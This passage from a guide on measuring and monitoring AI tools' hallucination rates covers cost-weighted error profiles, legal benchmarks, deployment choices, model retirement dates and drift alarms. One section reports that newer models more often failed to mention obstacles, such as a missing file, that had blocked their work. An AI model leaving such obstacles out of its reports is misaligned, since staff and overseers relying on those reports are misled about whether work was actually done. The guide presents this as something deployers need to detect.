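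These amounts cannot go straight into the formula, because they are the costs of errors that somebody found and a court or client acted on. If one in four uncaught inventions is later discovered and costs $10,000 on average, the expected cost of each uncaught invention is $2,500, plus any harm from the ones nobody notices. Several false citations in one brief usually lead to one order, so estimating a cost per brief is safer than multiplying by the number of citations.

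The public record is also mostly about citations. A wrong figure in a budget rarely leads to a published judgment, but it can still be expensive. A litigation firm might estimate that each invented citation it fails to catch costs $4,800. With the checks in the 8% example, the firm should choose tool A only if each uncaught wrong number costs it less than $400.

### Limits that no average can override

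An expected cost can look acceptable even when it includes an error that the organisation should not risk. One wrong drug dose in 50,000 answers adds little to an average, and the patient who bears the harm has no say in the calculation. For such errors, the organisation should set a maximum rate that may remain after checking, discard every combination of tool and checks that exceeds it, and compare the expected costs of the rest.

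Legal testing already uses a rule of this kind. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from tasks in which an agent works through a client's files and produces a document for lawyers. LawNext (2026) describes a task based on the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to read eight important contracts and some related papers, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 marking criteria. A single failed criterion could mean that the memo missed the clause that lets the company's largest customer leave.

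Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, and three models judge each document. Work that contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, scores zero even if it meets every criterion. Minor errors do not affect the score.

| | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score | Cost per task |
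|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | $39.84 |

Of the 15 leading entries, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the criteria but also had the most material hallucinations, roughly 50 times as many per task as GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort. Under the stricter rule, it ranks tenth, and Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, ranks 13th.

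Even this score builds in a judgment that omissions and hallucinations are equally bad, since either one reduces a document to zero. As a result, Muse Spark and GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) score less than a point apart although they fail in very different ways. A partner who knows what a deal memo should cover may spot a missing section quickly but would have to reopen the contracts to find a false statement. That partner should give more weight to the hallucination column than to the ranking.

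Showing that a tool meets a strict limit takes a lot of evidence. If each task was run once, 0.03 material hallucinations per task means three or four in 120 tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. To show directly that fewer than one output in 1,000 contains an uncaught invention, an evaluator would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find none.

Testing the tool and the check separately takes less work than testing them together. Suppose the profile gives an invented-citation rate of no more than 4%, and the lookup has caught all 150 fake references that the evaluator planted, so it probably misses no more than 2%. Multiplying the two rates shows that at most about 0.08% of the tool's citations would be invented and missed by the lookup. This works only if the planted references are as hard to catch as the ones the tool invents. If that rate is still too high,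 a person has to verify every citation, or the organisation should not use the tool for the task.

### Choosing how to deploy

The choice is wider than yes or no, and most organisations will combine several of these options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the tool as it is | Uncaught errors cost little. | Suggesting topics for a team meeting |
| Restrict it to some tasks | It does well on some tasks and badly on others. | Summaries of one company's accounts, but no comparisons between companies |
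| Add an automatic check | Software prevents more loss than it costs. | Looking up every reference |
| Route by task | Different tools are better at different work. | One tool for reading lists, another for financial summaries |
| Require human review | Software misses the error, and a reviewer's time costs less than the losses avoided. | A lawyer reads the judgment behind each rule that a memo states |
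| Reject it | No affordable check meets the limit, or the expected cost exceeds the work saved. | Dosage advice that reaches patients unchecked |

Routing each request to the tool that handles it better can greatly reduce errors when two tools have opposite weaknesses. Suppose one errs in 4% of research answers and 12% of summaries, and the other does the reverse. On an even mix of work, each errs in 8% of outputs. Perfect routing halves that to 4%, and the rate rises only to 4.8% if one request in ten goes to the wrong tool. Products such as GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides coding work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, already route requests. Artificial Analysis found that Fusion scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at half the cost per task. Fusion's routing is designed to balance performance against price, so a deployer that wants fewer errors of a given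 type would have to set its own rules.

A restriction works only if staff follow it. Someone with a tool that summarises accounts well will eventually ask it to compare two companies. Where the error rate is much higher on the restricted task than on the permitted one, blocking the request or attaching a warning to the answer is safer than relying on a policy document.

Review needs enough time and a named person who is responsible. In the March case, the Oregon Court of Appeals held that a lawyer who signs a brief certifies its citations, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. In the Delaware case, the local counsel said the filing had arrived at the last minute. The judge still found a breach of the professional rules but fined only the other two lawyers. An organisation that counts on a 40% catch rate should measure it under the deadlines its reviewers face.

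A second model can automatically check for some errors, but it may share the first model's misconceptions. Its miss rate, like a human reviewer's, has to be measured on errors the first model actually makes.

### When the costs are guesses

Nobody knows exactly what an uncaught wrong number costs in euros, so multiplying a measured error rate by an estimated cost still produces a guess. But choosing a tool by its total error rate also relies on a guess, because it assumes that every type of error does the same harm and is equally likely to be missed by the checks. That assumption is usually worse than a rough estimate by the people who would have to correct the errors.

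The decision also needs much less precision than the amounts suggest. The evaluator can vary one cost at a time and note where the cheapest option changes. In the example with the 8% tools, this gives:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Estimate | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | €500 | Below €55, A with a lookup; from €55 to €625, B with a lookup; above that, B with both checks |
| Invented citation | €1,000 | Up to €6,400, B with a lookup; above that, A with both checks |

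The organisation can choose B with some confidence. A would be the better choice only if the estimate for invented citations were more than six times too low, or the estimate for wrong numbers about nine times too high. Whether to add a review to B is much less certain, since the review would be justified if a wrong number cost €650 instead of €500. But at €650, B with a review and B without one differ by only about 20 cents per report, so choosing the wrong version would cost little.

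Both cost estimates can be wrong at once, so the evaluator should also try the least favourable combination that the people concerned consider plausible. With wrong numbers at €100 and invented citations at €3,000, A with a lookup would cost €9.50 per report and B €11.70. If that combination is realistic, the choice between A and B is unsettled again. The error rates and miss rates also have margins of error, so the evaluator should vary them in the same way. If varying a figure within its plausible range changes the decision, the evaluator should work on estimating that figure more precisely, by grading more outputs or finding out what past mistakes cost.

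### When a general score is enough

If one tool has lower rates for every error type that matters, refuses no more often and costs no more to run, it is the better choice however the buyer weighs those errors. A small pilot can often show this, even without a precise estimate of every error rate.

A single total is also sufficient when miss rate × cost is about the same for every error type, because expected loss is then proportional to the total error rate. This condition roughly holds when nobody checks the outputs and no kind of error does much more harm than another, as with internal notes that people read once. It also roughly holds when an expert verifies every sentence, although a tool with fewer errors will then save the expert time.

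An office may also write too few reports to justify a profile. Checking about 300 claims from each of two tools takes around 50 hours, or €2,500 at €50 an hour. In the example, B with a lookup costs €10.80 less per report than A with both checks. A buyer who saw two equal totals and picked at random would choose the wrong tool half the time, so the profile saves about €5.40 per report on average. It pays for itself after about 460 reports. An office that writes 20 a month would need almost two years to write that many, and both tools would probably have changed several times by then.

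## Keeping the profile current

A profile goes out of date when something it depends on changes, such as the model version, the tool's instructions or reasoning setting, the search index or document store, or the questions staff ask. The organisation can plan a test around the changes it makes itself, but the provider makes others, with notice that ranges from months to none.

A change in the mix of questions users ask is easy to miss because nobody decides to make it. Suppose a tool makes errors in 2% of answers about company policy and 10% of answers about contracts. If a quarter of the questions are about contracts, the overall error rate is 4%. If that share grows to half, the rate rises to 6%, although the tool is no worse at either task.

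### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Developers often offer a model under two names. A general name such as gpt-5-mini can point to a newer version later, while a dated name such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed version. A deployer should use the dated name if there is one, but it will stop working eventually.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date, according to its *Model deprecations* page. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* reports that OpenAI gives at least three months' notice for specialised variants but as little as two weeks for preview models, and may give less for urgent safety or compliance problems. Sixty days is enough time for a full profile, but two weeks is barely enough. OpenAI advises against using preview models for critical work unless the customer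 can switch quickly.

The company that hosts a model may set a different deprecation date from the model's developer. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gives 1 May for Claude Opus 4 on its platform, while Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* gives 15 June for Anthropic's own service. Anthropic tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email.

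Requests to a dated version usually fail after it is retired, which is disruptive but obvious. An automatic upgrade is easier to overlook. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft was scheduled to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them. If a customer did nothing, their application would have kept working but with a different model.

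Even an announced change can be unclear. OpenAI set 10 December 2026 as the shutdown date for several dated GPT-5 versions, and a developer using one of them asked in *Clarification needed* whether the general name gpt-5-mini would remain available. Private DevOps notes that the shutdown has no grace period and that Microsoft's Azure service follows a separate schedule. Recommended replacements can change too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed gpt-image-2 as the replacement for three image models, but a newer OpenAI table lists versions of gpt-image-2.6 for one of them, gpt-image-1-mini.

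Unannounced changes are hard to prove from outside. Full Fact got some inconsistent answers to its daily questions, but could not tell whether an update, chance or a different search result caused them. A deployer can rule out some of these causes by logging the model version, settings and retrieved passages. If these stay the same and the error rate still rises by more than chance would explain, the deployer should ask the provider what has changed.

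### A routine for catching changes

A small fixed set of questions is the quickest test. It might contain 60 questions from across the tool's tasks, all of which the tool has answered correctly in several runs. The organisation runs the set after every known change and once a week in between, in case the provider has changed something without notice. If each question has a 1% chance of failing by chance alone, at least one will fail in 45% of runs, but three or more will fail in only about 2%. Three failures are therefore a reasonable threshold for investigating.

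The expected answers can also go out of date, for instance when a company appoints a new finance director, so each one should include the date someone last confirmed it. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* scores timeliness separately from consistency, which it defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across wordings.

The fixed set cannot be used to estimate how often the tool errs in daily work, because its questions are few and familiar, and the tool initially answered all of them correctly. To estimate that rate, reviewers grade a fresh random sample of live answers and record the task for each. If the overall error rate rises, they can use the task labels to tell whether the tool got worse or the mix of requests changed.

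Staff should also have an easy way to report errors. The reports can't give an error rate, since people overlook many errors and report others twice, but they can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's hallucination tests for GPT-6 Astra used conversations that users had flagged, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same kind of test for its October update. A deployer can likewise keep the reported questions as a separate test set.

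Some events call for more than the routine:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or notice that the current one will retire | Run old and new side by side, then make a full new profile before switching. |
| New instructions or reasoning setting | Run the fixed set and the paired test of clear and ambiguous questions. |
| New search index or document store | Run the fixed set, then repeat the tests of citations and numbers. |
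| A task's share of requests changes by more than ten points | Recalculate the total, and grade more answers on that task if it grew. |
| An alarm that a second sample confirms | Make a full new profile, and restrict the tool in the meantime if the errors are costly. |
| The profile's expiry date | Make a full new profile. |

### Setting the alarm

Suppose the profile reports a hallucination rate of 4%, and people grade 100 random answers a week. They will find four errors a week on average, but sometimes seven or eight by chance. An alarm set at nine or more errors will go off falsely in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate doubles to 8%, the alarm will go off in only 41% of weeks.

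Pooling several weeks makes the alarm more sensitive:

| Answers pooled | Alarm at | False alarms | Catches a rise to 8% | Catches a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (100) | 9 errors | 1.9% | 41% | 15% |
| 2 weeks (200) | 15 errors | 1.5% | 64% | 22% |
| 4 weeks (400) | 25 errors | 2.0% | 92% | 45% |

Four weekly checks have an 88% chance of catching a doubling of the error rate at least once, but a 7% chance of a false alarm. Raising the weekly limit to ten errors cuts the chance of a false alarm over the four weeks to about 3%, but it also cuts the chance of catching the doubling to 73%. A single check of all 400 answers does better than weekly checks at either limit.

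Pooling delays detection. If the rate doubles halfway through the four weeks, the good weeks dilute the bad ones and the pooled alarm goes off only about 45% of the time. The organisation can add a weekly alarm at 12 errors to catch sudden large changes. It would give a false alarm less than once in 20 years, and would catch a jump to 16% in about nine weeks out of ten.

These figures assume that the baseline is exactly 4%. If the profile found 16 errors in 400 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 6.4%. At 6%, the weekly alarm would go off in 15% of weeks even if nothing had changed. If an organisation gets several alarms in the first two months while the fixed set shows no change, its baseline may have been too low.

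The limits also assume that people do the grading. A model that catches 85% of faulty answers and passes 95% of sound ones would flag 8.2% of answers when 4% are faulty and 11.4% when 8% are, so this doubling of the true rate raises the flagged rate by less than half. With 100 answers a week, the alarm would have to be set at 15 flags to keep false alarms below 2%, and it would catch the doubling in only about one week in six. Model grading is cheap enough to cover thousands of answers, and the larger sample makes up for this, provided that people regularly check that the grader's accuracy has not changed.

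An alarm is a reason to grade more answers before withdrawing the tool. A second sample of 200, with a limit of 13 errors, would confirm about 6% of false alarms and 82% of real doublings of the error rate.

### Why each error type needs its own count

An update can leave the total error rate unchanged while making the tool worse for a particular purpose. Suppose a new version cuts reference failures from 3% of answers to 1% but raises wrong numbers from 1% to 3%. The total is still 4%, so an alarm based on the total would be no more likely to go off. But in 400 answers, wrong numbers would rise from about four to about 12. An alarm set to go off at nine wrong numbers would detect this change about 85% of the time and give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

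OpenAI's November 2026 release shows how an average can hide such a change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the same model in its own software would not get those instructions automatically.

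An outside test gave a very different impression. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Both findings can be true, but a deployer whose staff rely on the tool's reports of finished work should care more about the omissions.

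In a hallucination profile, an unmentioned obstacle would usually count as an omission, which has its own column and is not counted in the hallucination rate. An organisation that tracked only that rate after the update could have missed the problem. But setting an alarm on every one of the seven columns would produce too many false alarms, so it is better to set them only for the three or four error types that would change the deployment decision and record the rest.

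### When the test changes instead of the tool

A tool's reported error rate can change even when the tool has not. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' scores fell. The firm published a chart of old and new scores and noted that the drop reflects "the dataset change, not model regression".

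The change affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. The evaluator then drops 30 easy questions, all of which the model had answered correctly:

| | 100 questions | 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 20% | 29% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

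The conditional rate stays the same because its denominator excludes correct answers. If the evaluator also dropped questions the model got wrong, that rate would change too.

Changing the grader has a similar effect. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, but the programs that check the results have been updated. Version 2 of CritPt, a physics test, has 70 problems instead of 71, and models now solve them with a tool that runs code. In both cases, a difference between a model's old and new scores could come from the change in the test.

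A new grader can change an organisation's measured error rate even when the true rate stays the same. At a true error rate of 8%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 11.4% of answers. A better grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, flags 8.1%. Someone who replaced the grader and the tool in the same week might credit the new tool with the whole drop. The evaluator should change one at a time and use the new grader to regrade stored answers from the old tool.

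Providers can also withdraw the models used as graders. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade HalluHard's programming answers, and OpenAI's December shutdown includes the dated version of that model. An organisation that relies on a model grader should therefore keep a few hundred human-labelled answers, so that it can test a replacement on the same answers.

When the tool changes, the deployer should test both versions on the same questions, with the same grader, while the old one is still available. A developer's published scores are no substitute for this test. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the GPT-6 Astra launch quotes a disclaimer that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they may not describe the effort setting a deployer uses.

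In this invented comparison, both versions answer 300 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 270 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 6 |

The error rate falls from 8% in the old version to 4% in the new one. Only the 24 questions on which the versions differ help to compare them. The new version corrects 18 errors and makes six new ones. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The evaluator should still read the six new errors. If all six are wrong dates in contracts, a legal department may want to keep the old version until it has a way to check dates.

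### A one-page record

A written record lets someone who did not run the tests see what they covered and when they stop being valid. This one is for an invented tool:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and use | Contract assistant for the legal department; summaries and questions about supplied contracts only |
| Model and host | Fixed version dated 15 September 2026, from the developer's own service; no retirement date announced |
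| Settings | Medium reasoning; web search off; instructions version 7; document store of 2 November |
| Test date | 9–20 November 2026 |
| Sample | 400 requests drawn at random from October's logs |
| Grader | Two lawyers; on 100 answers that both graded, they agreed on 93 |
| Any hallucination | 4.0% (2.5–6.4%) |
| Wrong number | 2.0% (1.0–3.9%) |
| Reference failure | 0.5% (0.1–1.8%) |
| Other hallucinations | 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) |
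| Omission, counted separately | 5.0% (3.3–7.6%) |
| Checks in use | A script lists figures; a lawyer compares each one with the contract |
| Alarms, per 400 answers | 25 hallucinations |
| Owner | Deputy head of legal operations |
| Expires | 20 May 2027, or at any change of model, settings or document store |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Each faulty answer counts once, under its most serious hallucination. The record should also link to the questions, answers and grades, which the next evaluator will need for a side-by-side comparison.

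The six-month limit is based on judgement, not on measurements of how long a profile stays accurate. A team that uses a general model name or relies on web search should choose a shorter limit. The owner should also check the provider's notices at least monthly, including pages such as OpenAI's *Changelog*.

### What monitoring costs

At five minutes per answer, grading 100 answers a week takes just over eight hours, which comes to about €21,700 a year at €50 an hour. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on how much work the tool does and how much an error costs.

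Suppose the error rate doubles from 4% to 8% once a year, all the additional errors are wrong numbers that cost €500 each if uncaught, and reviewers miss 60% of them. The doubling then costs €12 per report. With a full profile every six months and no monitoring, it would go unnoticed for three months on average. If monitoring cuts that to one month, it saves €24 a year for each report written in a typical month, and breaks even at about 900 reports a month. A large insurer or bank could easily write more than that, but a small law firm would not.

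A small organisation can do a reduced version in about three hours a month. It uses a fixed model version, puts that version's retirement date in a calendar, and runs 30 fixed questions once a month and at every change. It also keeps a shared list of reported errors and grades 25 random answers a month, or 75 a quarter. With a baseline error rate of 4%, an alarm set at seven errors a quarter would go off falsely about 3% of the time. It would detect a doubling of the error rate only 39% of the time, but a rise to 16% about 96% of the time.

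With so few answers, the organisation should not treat a quarter with no measured increase in errors as evidence that nothing has changed. It should rely more on checks that work on every output, such as looking up each reference, and avoid using the tool for tasks where a doubled error rate would do serious harm. Several offices that use the same product with the same settings could also pool their graded answers. Four offices would have 300 a quarter, enough to detect most doublings of the error rate.
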